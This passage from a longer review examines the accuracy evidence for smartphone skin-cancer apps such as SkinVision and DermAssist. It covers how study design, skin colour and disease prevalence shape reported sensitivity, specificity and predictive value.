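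*Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (Sangers et al., 2022) avoided several of these problems. Between January and August 2020, the researchers recruited 372 adults at several centres, each with at least one suspicious lesion. They ran the app after a doctor had made a clinical diagnosis but before histology results were available. They tested 785 lesions, of which 418 were suspicious and 367 were harmless ones added as controls. The app's sensitivity was 86.9% and its specificity was 70.4%. SkinVision paid for the study through an unrestricted grant but had no part in its design, analysis or publication.

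The third study was the Basel test, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), by Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, all of whom worked at hospitals or universities. Between January and June 2021 they examined 1,204 pigmented lesions on 114 patients who had had a melanoma or were at high risk of one. They excluded people with skin types V and VI, so the results do not cover dark skin. Trained staff photographed each lesion with an iPhone. Two body-scanning devices also rated the lesions, using close-up images from a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin.

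SkinVision flagged 224 of the 1,204 lesions as high risk, about 25 times as many as the nine that dermatologists considered suspicious. Pathologists examined 61 lesions and found only six melanomas. The app and the dermatologists had each flagged five of the six. Among the 55 examined lesions that were not melanomas, the app cleared 60% and the dermatologists 93%.

### Why studies of one app disagree

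The table lists the main SkinVision results. "Positives" are the lesions the app was supposed to flag. The last column is the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which would be about 100 if the app were guessing.

| Study | Positives / lesions | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thissen and colleagues, revised app with questionnaire | 35 / 108 | Histology or dermatologist | 80% | 78% | 158 |
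| Udrea and colleagues | 285 / about 6,300 | Mostly histology for cancers, dermatologist's view of a photograph for the rest | 95.1% | 78.3% | 173 |
| Sangers and colleagues, all lesions | about 275 / 785 | Histology or dermatologist | 86.9% | 70.4% | 157 |
| Sangers and colleagues, histology only | part of the 785 | Histology | 89.8% | 32.9% | 123 |
| Jahn and colleagues, histology only | 6 / 61 | Histology | 83.3% | 60.0% | 143 |
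| Jahn and colleagues, all lesions | 75 / 1,204 | Dermatologist and two devices | 41.3% | 82.9% | 124 |

The 41.3% can be reconstructed from the counts in the paper. The dermatologist and both devices all classed 1,129 lesions as harmless, which leaves 75 that at least one of them did not. SkinVision flagged 31 of those 75. This is not the share of melanomas that the app found. Pathologists confirmed only six melanomas in the whole study, so most of the lesions that the app "missed" were probably harmless. The figure shows that SkinVision's results often differed from those of two other devices, which used much better images.

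The 83.3% sensitivity is based on only six real melanomas, so one more miss would have reduced it to 67%. Neither of Jahn and colleagues' sensitivity figures is a good estimate of how many melanomas the app catches. Their strongest finding is the number of false alarms.

An app's measured specificity depends heavily on which harmless lesions the researchers include, and adding obviously harmless moles can raise it. In Sangers and colleagues' study, the app correctly rated as low risk 80.1% of the harmless controls but only 45.5% of the suspicious lesions that turned out to be harmless. The overall specificity of 70.4% is a weighted average of the two, which implies that controls made up about 72% of the harmless lesions. It would have been about 63% with equal numbers of each kind and 45.5% with no controls.

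Restricting a study to lesions with histology has the opposite effect. Doctors send lesions to a pathologist because they are worried about them, so the harmless lesions in this group are the ones that look most like cancer. This is why specificity fell to 32.9%, as Jahn and colleagues report, when Sangers and colleagues' results were limited to lesions with histology. Such a study also leaves out most of the moles people have.

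The studies also differ in which ratings they count as a pass and which as an alarm. SkinVision used to have a moderate rating, which advised users to consult a doctor, but less urgently than a high rating did. Freeman and colleagues found that counting moderate ratings as alarms raised sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points and lowered specificity by 11 to 45. Jahn and colleagues describe a three-level scale but recorded only the high-risk ratings, so any lesion the app rated medium in Basel would have counted as a pass.

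Results also depend on the phone used. Sangers and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.0% on an iPhone and 83.0% on an Android phone, while Jahn and colleagues used only an iPhone. Sensitivity also varied by place on the body, at 92.9% in skin folds and 84.2% on smooth skin. The software changes between studies as well, and Freeman and colleagues could not establish whether three studies of SkinVision had used the same version.

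Some researchers test apps on stored images instead of patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) used 102 images covering a range of skin tones. This method is quick and tests every app on the same lesions, but the images may be easier to assess than lesions in patients. A 2024 review, *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, compared three studies of mobile apps. The study that used a public set of test images reported better sensitivity and specificity than the two that used clinic patients.

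The studies differ too much in design to safely attribute the gap between their results to the company's involvement, even though the one with SkinVision employees among its authors has the highest total. Sangers and colleagues' results are probably the most useful for someone worried about a particular mole. They suggest that the app catches almost nine in ten cancers and precancers but raises a false alarm for more than half of the harmless lesions that look suspicious. However, these figures come from clinic patients with a median age of 71.

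Later papers tend to leave out such distinctions. Smak Gregoor and colleagues, describing the app in their study of the Dutch insurance scheme, give its sensitivity as 87–95% and its specificity as 70–78%. The lower figures are the headline results from Sangers and colleagues, and the higher ones are from Udrea and colleagues. A reader could easily mistake each range for the margin of error around one measurement, but the two studies tested different lesions and had different weaknesses.

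### The makers' case

Makers can fairly object that much of this evidence concerns old software. On the mixed set of 108 lesions in Thissen and colleagues' study, the original SkinVision had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 75%, which is no better than guessing. The revised version reached 71% and 56%, and then 80% and 78% when it also used answers to questions about the lesion's features and symptoms. The sum of sensitivity and specificity rose by 26 points with the new image analysis and by another 31 with the questions. The questions apparently helped more, although with only 35 cancers and precancers some of the difference may be luck.

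Apps can improve, so a bad result from 2014 or 2015 should not count against a version released years later. But the Northwestern team tested apps available in 2026, and none reached both targets. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a review published the same year, concludes that the evidence does not support using smartphone apps on their own to diagnose melanoma.

The makers' better argument is that an app should be compared with the care its users could otherwise get. *Development of smartphone apps for skin cancer risk assessment* (de Carvalho, Noels and colleagues, 2019) points out that specialists are not always easy to reach, that countries are unlikely to introduce screening for everyone, and that family doctors are not very accurate at telling harmless growths from cancers. All five authors also worked on the Udrea study, so they were hardly neutral, but these points are reasonable.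 A dermatologist would be more accurate than the app, but many users may not have access to one.

If all users follow an app's advice, the share of those with a melanoma who go to a doctor equals the app's sensitivity. Assuming the doctor recognises the melanoma, the app leads to more melanomas being found only if its sensitivity is higher than the share who would have been diagnosed without it. An app with a sensitivity of 87% would therefore help unless at least 87% would have been diagnosed anyway. If that share were only half, an app with a sensitivity of 42%, the lowest in the Northwestern test, would still do harm.

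The accuracy studies can't settle this because they did not measure how many users would otherwise have seen a doctor. Freeman and colleagues note that people who skip an appointment because of an app's result do not appear in the studies. In the Dutch insurance scheme, doctors found extra cancers and precancers among app users. But Smak Gregoor and colleagues counted a photograph as high risk if either the algorithm or a dermatologist rated it that way, so the result cannot be credited to the algorithm alone.

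Comparing the app with no doctor also fits only part of the makers' aim. *Smart Phone App Uses Machine Learning To Triage Skin Cancers*, an interview about the Udrea study, describes that aim as guiding people who need treatment into the health system and reducing unnecessary visits to general practitioners. An imperfect app may well be better than nothing for somebody who would never have made an appointment. But the app can only prevent an unnecessary visit if the person would otherwise have gone, and for that person it should be compared with the doctor.

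*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* describes a Dutch pilot study of this harder case, using SkinVision, an app that had already been on the market for years. From November 2021 to June 2022, researchers recruited patients who had already contacted one of three general practices about a suspicious lesion. They wanted to learn how many visits for harmless lesions the app could save and how many cancers it would wrongly clear, so they could work out how large a full study would need to be.

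### What a class I file would have needed

Freeman and colleagues describe the study they would have liked to find. It would recruit smartphone users who are worried about a mole and have them photograph it with their own phones. It would include lesions whether or not doctors refer them for further assessment, with histology for those referred and follow-up for the rest. It would also report every photograph the app could not assess.

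Including such a study in a class I file would have exposed most of the problems described above. Results from users' own phones would have revealed the gap between iPhone and Android. Separate figures for plain and suspicious moles would have shown how much of the specificity came from easy cases, and a count of failed photographs would have shown how often users got no answer. The manufacturer would also have had to state the software version and the cut-off, so readers could tell whether the results applied to the app on sale. The directive did not require any of these details.

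The file would also have needed enough melanomas. An app that catches exactly 90% of melanomas has a little under a 5% chance of catching 29 out of 29. So a maker that wants to show, at the usual standard of statistical evidence, that its app catches more than 90% needs at least 29 melanomas, and more if the app misses any. It would need as many again for each group of users for whom it wanted to make the same claim.

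In Basel, only six of 1,204 lesions were confirmed melanomas, even though every patient was at high risk. At that rate, a maker would have to test about 5,800 lesions to find 29 melanomas, and then follow up the thousands that nobody removed. Among ordinary users, it would probably have to test many more. Testing an app on old clinic photographs is far cheaper and could still meet the directive's requirement for a clinical evaluation.

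## How accuracy changes with skin colour

None of the SkinVision figures above is specifically for dark skin, and the Basel study excluded people with Fitzpatrick types V and VI. The evidence on skin colour comes from studies of other tools. Some were products that the public could use, but these were mostly general tools for rashes, infections and other everyday complaints. The rest were research models, which are classifiers that scientists build or borrow for experiments. The experiments on research models are better designed, and several are about cancer, but they do not test any of the cancer apps that people download.

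### Skin Image Search in Uganda

First Derm, a company whose dermatologists answer questions about users' photographs, also offered a free online app called Skin Image Search. A user uploaded two photographs and received a list of five possible conditions, with the most likely first. The company reported that the right diagnosis was on the list 69.9% of the time and at the top 31.6% of the time. The developers had trained the app on 63,237 images, of which an estimated 5–10% showed black skin.

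In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (2023), Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues ran the app on 123 photographs of type VI skin that patients had sent to a Ugandan telehealth company between January and March 2018. The app listed the right diagnosis for 21 photographs (17%) and put it first for 11 (9%). First Derm's founder, Alexander Börve, co-wrote the paper. According to Physics World's *AI dermatology tool needs more diverse skin types in its training datasets* (2019), he had asked the Ugandan team for help because he knew his company had few images of black skin.

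Skin colour probably does not explain the whole fall from 70% to 17%. The company itself reported the 70% figure, using its own images of mostly light skin, and the Ugandan test included no light-skinned patients for comparison. The diseases also differed. Fungal infections were the largest group in Uganda, with 33 photographs, and the app recognised none of them. Börve told Physics World that African patients often see a doctor later, when a fungal infection may have whitened the skin or damaged the hair, and that the app mistook such cases for psoriasis or hair loss.

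Leaving out the fungal infections raises the app's score only to 21 of 90, or 23%, so they can't be the main reason for the fall. But there were other differences. At least a quarter of the patients were four years old or younger, and the photographs included burns, scars and cysts. The app could name only 33 diseases, so it would have missed anything else on skin of any colour. General practitioners made the reference diagnoses, some of which may have been wrong.

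The paper's best result is doubtful too. Kamulegeya and colleagues report that the app put the right diagnosis first for 80% of dermatitis images. Their table lists 20 dermatitis images, so 80% would be 16 correct first choices, but the app made only 11 in the entire test. Either the 80% refers to a smaller group or one of the figures is wrong.

The test is still good evidence that a company's accuracy figure was useless to a particular group of people, but not evidence about melanoma, because none of the growths the paper names was a skin cancer. The version of the app tested was also old, from April 2018. By late 2019 First Derm had a newer one, trained on more than 300,000 photographs. The company again gave an overall figure, claiming that the app's top three suggestions included the right answer about 80% of the time.

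### The photographs behind DermAssist

The public evidence on Google's DermAssist, which had a class I CE mark, concerns the photographs used to develop and test the model. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe an early version that distinguished 26 common conditions. They developed it on 14,021 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states and tested it on 3,756 later cases. Its first-choice diagnosis matched that of a panel of dermatologists 71% of the time.

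To check for bias, the researchers calculated accuracy by skin type. The first choice was right for 69–72% of patients in each of types II, III and IV, the only types that made up at least 5% of the data. There was very little data on the darkest skin. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) reports that type V made up under 3% of the validation data and type VI a single case. A critic quoted by Euronews gave matching figures for Google's published data, 2.7% and one person. If the 2.7% refers to the 3,756 test cases, about 100 people had type V skin.

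Days after Google announced the tool in May 2021, Vice's *Google’s New Dermatology App Wasn’t Designed for People With Darker Skin* reported that types V and VI made up only 3.5% of the 64,837 images in the original dataset. Google's second study, on whether the system helped doctors, had no patients with type VI, as MedCity News also reported. Google's announcement, *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions* (2021), said the model accounted for a range of skin types and described the darkest end of that range as "brown skin that rarely burns", which fits type V better than type VI.

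Google replied to Vice that the whole field lacks images of non-white patients and that its researchers had kept this problem in mind throughout. It said it had since added millions more curated images and data donated by thousands of people. It also shared slides in which the system was 87.9% accurate for Black patients, the highest figure for any ethnic group.

The slides do not settle the matter, because ethnicity is a poor guide to skin colour. In the original dataset, 6.8% of people identified as Black but only 3.5% had type V or VI skin, so many of the Black patients must have had a lighter type on record, or none. The second study had no type VI patients, so its accuracy figures cannot apply to them. The added images may have helped a great deal, but the reply did not include the number that showed dark skin. The published data give good reason to doubt DermAssist's accuracy on very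 dark skin, but they do not measure it.

### Matched cancers on light and dark skin

The best-known test of research models deals with cancer and compares similar cases. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, compiled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020.

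For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the researchers looked for one with the same biopsy diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and their diagnoses had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. Where the researchers found no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis and kept the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same. This produced 208 photographs of light skin with 49 cancers, and 207 of dark skin with 48. The other 241 photographs, of types III and IV, were not matched.

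The researchers tested three models. ModelDerm had a public online interface, so it was the closest to a product. DeepDerm was their reconstruction of the 2017 classifier that had matched dermatologists, and HAM 10000 was trained on a public collection of close-up dermatoscope images. The table gives each model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

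| Model | Original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not done | not done |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did worse on dark skin than on light skin. At the cut-offs chosen from their original data, ModelDerm flagged about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, while DeepDerm flagged about 34 and 11. HAM 10000 missed most cancers on skin of any colour. Moving the cut-off would not have helped DeepDerm on dark skin, because its AUROC there was 0.50, which means its scores distinguished cancers from other lesions no better than chance.

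However, more than half of each model's drop from its original score also occurred on light skin. DeepDerm fell from 0.88 to 0.61 on light skin and to 0.50 on dark skin. Every lesion in DDI had worried a doctor enough to be biopsied, and many were uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the models' training images. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only the common diseases, all three models improved. ModelDerm, whose training images came from white and Asian patients, no longer did worse on dark skin, but the other two models, trained mostly on images of white patients, still did.

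The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by training them further on DDI photographs. This closed the gap, and both models then did slightly better on dark skin than on light. Without the new images, training methods meant to make a model fairer had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap, which supports the view that the model had lacked suitable examples. But the fine-tuned scores of 0.72 to 0.77 are far below the original 0.88 and 0.92. The DDI photographs also all came from one institution, so a fine-tuned model might do less well on dark skin photographed at home.

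### An even-handed model with uneven results

A model can be equally accurate on all skin colours and still help some patients more than others. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors looked at photographs from a set of 364, covering 46 diseases, and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw a model's suggestion and could change their answer. Most of the diseases were inflammatory, so the study did not test mole checking.

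Without help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, although the difference for dermatologists could have been due to chance. The gap was seven points for primary-care doctors who said they saw mostly or only white patients.

The model was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin types. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. But they widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points among primary-care doctors, while Groh and colleagues found no clear widening among dermatologists. They propose that primary-care doctors who receive a suggestion may not know what to rule out on dark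 skin.

An assessor who tested this model alone would have correctly called it fair, because the inequality appeared only when certain doctors used it. Someone checking their own mole at home has less training than any of these doctors, so testing the app's ratings by skin colour would still not show what users do with those ratings.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The results from DDI and the doctors' experiment are now dated, and the models have improved. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) reviewed 18 studies published since 2020 and found that average AUROC rose from about 0.83 in 2020–2021 to 0.89 in 2024–2025. In the six studies that reported results by skin type, the combined AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

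That difference of 0.07 is smaller than those in DDI, but it may not be a sign of progress. Tjiu and Lu put type IV in the darker group, and if most of that group had type IV, results for type VI could be much worse than the average. They also found an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 in smartphone settings. Someone with dark skin who uses a phone app may face both disadvantages, and Tjiu and Lu do not report whether they add up.

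Models that handle both text and images also have trouble with dark skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compared several of them by their accuracy on the skin type each handled worst. For two open medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, that was type VI, with accuracies of 28.1% and 9.8%. SkinGPT-R1, designed with fairness in mind, did much better on this measure. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a difference of 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, based on one dermatologist's ratings. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot, was less accurate for melanoma on types III to VI than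 on types I and II.

Two recent studies have questioned whether skin colour is the main problem. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025), by Rikhye, Loh and colleagues at Google and Stanford, used 2,250 new cases to test a successor to the model in Google's 2019 paper. It found no link between the model's errors and skin type, but the kind of disease did matter. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, accuracy rose from 74% to 84% on photographs taken by clinicians and from 71% to 79% on those taken by patients.

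The finding about disease is convincing, but the one about skin type relies on only 63 patients with types V and VI. The margin of error on accuracy for these patients is about 11 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten points. About a quarter of all the cases were growths, benign or malignant, which suggests around 15 among these 63 patients. Most of those were probably harmless, so the study provides very little evidence about cancer on dark skin.

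Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of unfamiliar diseases. They took three existing models and a fourth they had trained on skin cancer, froze the weights of all four, and trained a small new final stage for each task. On DDI, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category, differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-type groups. The worst group was not always the darkest, and the skin-cancer model did worst on the lightest skin. That model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on the cancers it was trained on to 0.21 on a collection dominated by other skin conditions. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases affect accuracy more than skin tone does.

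They may be right about general skin diagnosis, but their two numbers are hard to compare. Guessing would score about 0.14 on the test of unfamiliar diseases, which had seven categories, and 0.50 on the skin-tone test, which had two. A difference of 0.14 on the skin-tone test is therefore more than a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect score. But even if a model were equally accurate on all skin tones, the gap between the best and worst of three groups would almost never be zero, because small samples vary by chance. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the paper describes this analysis as underpowered.

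Another, simpler reason why the new study found no consistent disadvantage for dark skin is that it trained the final stage of each model on DDI photographs, which include plenty of dark skin. Fine-tuning on those photographs had closed the gap in 2022 too. The two studies are therefore compatible. A model used without further training, as it is by someone using a finished app, can fail on dark skin, but even limited retraining on suitable images can remove much of the difference.

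### Why dark skin is harder for these models

The best-supported cause is the shortage of images. Developers often can't count how many they have of each skin type. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, reports that only 2.1% of the images in the datasets examined had skin-type labels. The same review describes a model trained mainly on East Asian skin that did poorly on White Americans, so a mismatch between the training images and the people being checked can also disadvantage pale skin. Börve's rule of thumb was at least 500 images of each disease, and another 500 of the same disease on black skin.

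Equal numbers of training images might still not produce equal accuracy across skin colours. Aggarwal's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) trained one model on lighter skin and another on darker skin, using equal numbers of images. The models had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous skin cancer. The model for lighter skin did better on every measure, according to the summary in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Each set had only 150 images, so the evidence is weak, but it fits a suggestion in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) that lesions can blend into dark skin.

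Some developers try to make up for the shortage of dark-skin images by generating artificial ones or by giving the few real ones more weight in training. But *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, warns that image generators can also underrepresent dark skin and produce pictures that are unreliable for diagnosis.

Accuracy also varies with skin colour because the diseases and the body sites they affect differ. Melanoma in people with dark skin is more often on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where it looks different from a melanoma on the back. A model may therefore fail because of the site rather than the colour. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that inflammation on skin types V and VI often appears purple, brown or grey rather than red. This matters more for rashes than for moles. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026,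 says studies of images taken through a dermatoscope rarely report accuracy by skin type, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pigmentation from the effects of lesion mix, body site and how the picture was taken.

The camera may add to the problem, because phones set exposure and colour balance automatically, and a setting that suits the background may lose detail in dark skin. In DDI, however, three dermatologists scored the quality of every photograph and found no significant difference between light and dark skin. Poor photographs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in accuracy, unless the dermatologists missed errors in colour. Clinic staff took those photographs from a standard distance, though, and people using an app at home in dim light may take much worse ones.

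Mislabelled training images are the cause of the accuracy gap that an assessor is most likely to miss. When the three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs by majority vote, they recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases the figures were 93% and 62%. Many developers use this kind of judgement to label their training images, so a cancer that the dermatologists miss is labelled harmless, and the model learns to classify similar cancers as harmless too.

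The same mistake can then hide the model's errors in testing. Suppose a dark-skinned test group has 100 cancers, and a panel working from photographs recognises 59. A model that copies the panel perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% and a true sensitivity of 59%. Labels confirmed by biopsy avoid this problem. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that HAM 10000 ranked lesions best on DDI partly because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in its training data. Both Google studies described above relied on panels. Doctors rarely biopsy rashes, so a panel is often the only option for them, but suspected cancers can be biopsied.

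### Objections to the measurements

The Fitzpatrick scale records how skin reacts to sun, so critics say it is the wrong tool for measuring colour. Raters may also disagree about a person's Fitzpatrick type, especially when they have only a photograph. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, a 2025 comparison, lists two alternatives that measure tone directly, the Monk Skin Tone scale, with 10 shades, and the Pantone SkinTone Guide, with 138. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) treats tone as continuous instead of using categories, because two people of the same type can differ considerably in tone.

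These weaknesses are real, but they don't explain the gap. If raters put people in the wrong group at random, the groups become mixed and the measured difference usually shrinks. A crude scale is therefore a better reason to doubt a study that finds no gap than one that finds a large one. However, an error that also affects the diagnosis can create a false gap. For example, an underexposed photograph can make skin look darker and the lesion harder to judge. DDI largely avoided this problem by taking skin type from the notes of in-person visits as well as from photographs. Two dermatologists reviewed every case, and their assessments differed from the notes in fewer than 1% of cases.

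Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a less accurate app would miss fewer cancers among them in total, but the low total does not help a person whose melanoma is missed. Daneshjou and colleagues note that doctors already diagnose skin cancer later in patients with darker skin, and false reassurance from an app would add to the delay. Rarity also makes an average misleading, because an app could miss nearly every melanoma on dark skin with little effect on its overall sensitivity.

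### Cancer apps on sale

For marketed cancer apps, lower accuracy on dark skin is an inference. The Ugandan test did not cover skin cancer, and the evidence on DermAssist mostly concerns who was represented in the data. Shah and Agarwal's 102 images covered a range of skin tones, but dividing so small a set by tone leaves few cancers in each group. ModelDerm's 6 out of 48 does not measure SkinVision's accuracy on dark skin.

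The inference is still reasonable. Image classifiers built in much the same way missed more cancers on dark skin in a matched test with biopsies, and at least one of the causes applies to SkinVision, whose developers trained it on dermatologists' ratings of photographs. The apps are probably less accurate on dark skin, but the size of the gap is unknown and could vary a lot between them. An app trained on a varied set of images with biopsy labels may have little or no gap.

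Measuring accuracy on dark skin would take time, because a maker would need at least 29 melanomas to show a sensitivity above 90%, and melanomas on dark skin are hard to find. Daneshjou and colleagues collected only 48 cancers of all kinds on skin types V and VI from ten years of biopsies at Stanford's clinics. No small company could easily do better alone. Reviewers of two professional devices, DermaSensor and DERM, also wanted more evidence on darker skin.

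An app's maker can measure how often it raises a false alarm on dark skin, or fails to assess the photograph, without any melanoma cases. It needs volunteers with harmless moles and their own phones. Recruiting enough people is feasible. *Emerging Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* describes an Indian app for 40 common skin conditions whose study included 5,014 patients with skin of colour. A class I file could have included false-alarm and failure rates from the start, at a fraction of the cost of a melanoma study.

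## Why an accuracy figure does not carry over to another population

An app's sensitivity and specificity are averages over whoever was in the test. The app's deployment population, meaning the people, lesions, cameras and settings it is used on, is usually different, and this difference is called a population shift. Melanoma may be rarer among users than among the test patients, the users may have a different mix of skin colours, or they may photograph kinds of lesion that the test left out. Simple arithmetic can correct for a change in how common the disease is, and for a change in the mix of groups if somebody has measured accuracy in each group separately. For unfamiliar lesions and photographs, an assessor usually needs new cases with confirmed diagnoses.

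### When melanoma is rarer

A user with a high-risk result wants to know how likely the mole is to be a melanoma. The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. Suppose a share *p* of all cases are melanomas. The app correctly flags *p* × sensitivity of all cases and wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

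PPV = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The earlier example of 1,000 adults, with four missed melanomas and over 200 false alarms, used a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%. Those figures came from a test on 144 pigmented lesions, of which 26 (18%) were melanomas. Freeman and colleagues assumed for the example that only 3% of people had a melanoma. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to the test, the example and a hypothetical group of users in which one case in 1,000 is a melanoma.

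| Share of cases that are melanoma | High-risk results that are right (PPV) | Low-risk results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 48% | 1 in 31 |
| 3% | 11.5% | 1 in 214 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1 in about 6,600 |

In a million cases at the lowest prevalence, the app would flag 880 of the 1,000 melanomas, along with almost 210,000 harmless lesions. A high-risk result multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 4.2 (0.88 divided by 0.21) wherever the app is used, so at this prevalence a flagged lesion is still very unlikely to be melanoma. To bring the PPV back to 11.5%, the app would need a specificity of about 99.3%, but no app in the 2026 Northwestern test exceeded 80%.

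The same arithmetic applies to other scans. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that recommends needle biopsies. Its recommendations would be right 29% of the time if 5% of the nodules were cancerous, and 95% of the time if 70% were. According to the paper, this calculation does not establish how the system would perform on a different range of cases. The same caveat applies to skin apps. In a healthier population, a larger share of moles are ordinary ones, which are easier to recognise as harmless, so specificity would probably rise and the PPV of 0.4% may be too low. But even with 90% specificity, the PPV at the lowest prevalence would be under 1%.

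Prevalence also affects where to put the cut-off between low and high risk. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, SkinVision's developers looked for the highest sensitivity while keeping specificity above a minimum, for example 80%. At that minimum, the app wrongly flags one harmless lesion in five as high risk. This may be acceptable in a clinic where many lesions are cancers, but if one in 1,000 cases among users is a melanoma, it means about 200 false alarms for every melanoma.

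Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how changes in prevalence affect performance on 30 medical image tasks, none of which used ordinary photographs of skin. They developed networks on balanced data and tested them on sets where one class was up to ten times as common as another. Overall accuracy changed by up to 18 percentage points, and cut-offs tuned on the original data were no longer the best. They propose estimating the prevalence in the new setting and adjusting the model's scores to match, which requires no new diagnoses. This assumes that each disease looks the same in both settings, and they still consider a test on real data from the new setting indispensable.

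Few developers seem to make this adjustment. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers that had used some of the same image collections, and only one mentioned recalibrating the scores. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early cancer in the gullet, still describes prevalence shift as a problem that common development methods don't handle well enough.

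### When the mix of groups changes

Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivity in each group:

overall sensitivity = *w*₁ × *S*₁ + *w*₂ × *S*₂ + …

Here *S* is a group's sensitivity and *w* is its share of the cancers. The hypothetical app from earlier catches 90% of melanomas on lighter skin and 60% on darker skin. If 5% of the cancers in a test are on darker skin, its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. If 70% are on darker skin, the same app's overall sensitivity is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%.

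Overall sensitivity weights each group by its share of the cancers rather than its share of the users, so recruiting a representative group of users is not enough. Suppose half the users have darker skin, but melanoma is 20 times rarer among them. They would have only one in 21 of the melanomas, and the overall sensitivity would be 88.6%. A maker could truthfully say that half its test users had darker skin and still publish a figure that barely reflects how well the app detects melanoma in them.

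An assessor can also work backwards from an overall figure to the worst result it could hide. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for this. The worst case is that all the missed cancers are in one group:

lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *w*

If the formula gives a negative number, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero. An app with an overall sensitivity of 88.5% could therefore miss every cancer in a group that accounts for up to 11.5% of the cancers. Walston and colleagues apply the formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients, so the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero.

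In these examples, *w* is a group's share of the patients, which works only if the disease is equally common in every group. For melanoma, this would be far too reassuring. In the hypothetical app above, setting *w* to the share of users with darker skin (one half) would suggest that sensitivity on darker skin is at least 77%, although it is actually 60%. With the correct value, that group's share of melanoma cases (one in 21), the formula does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity.

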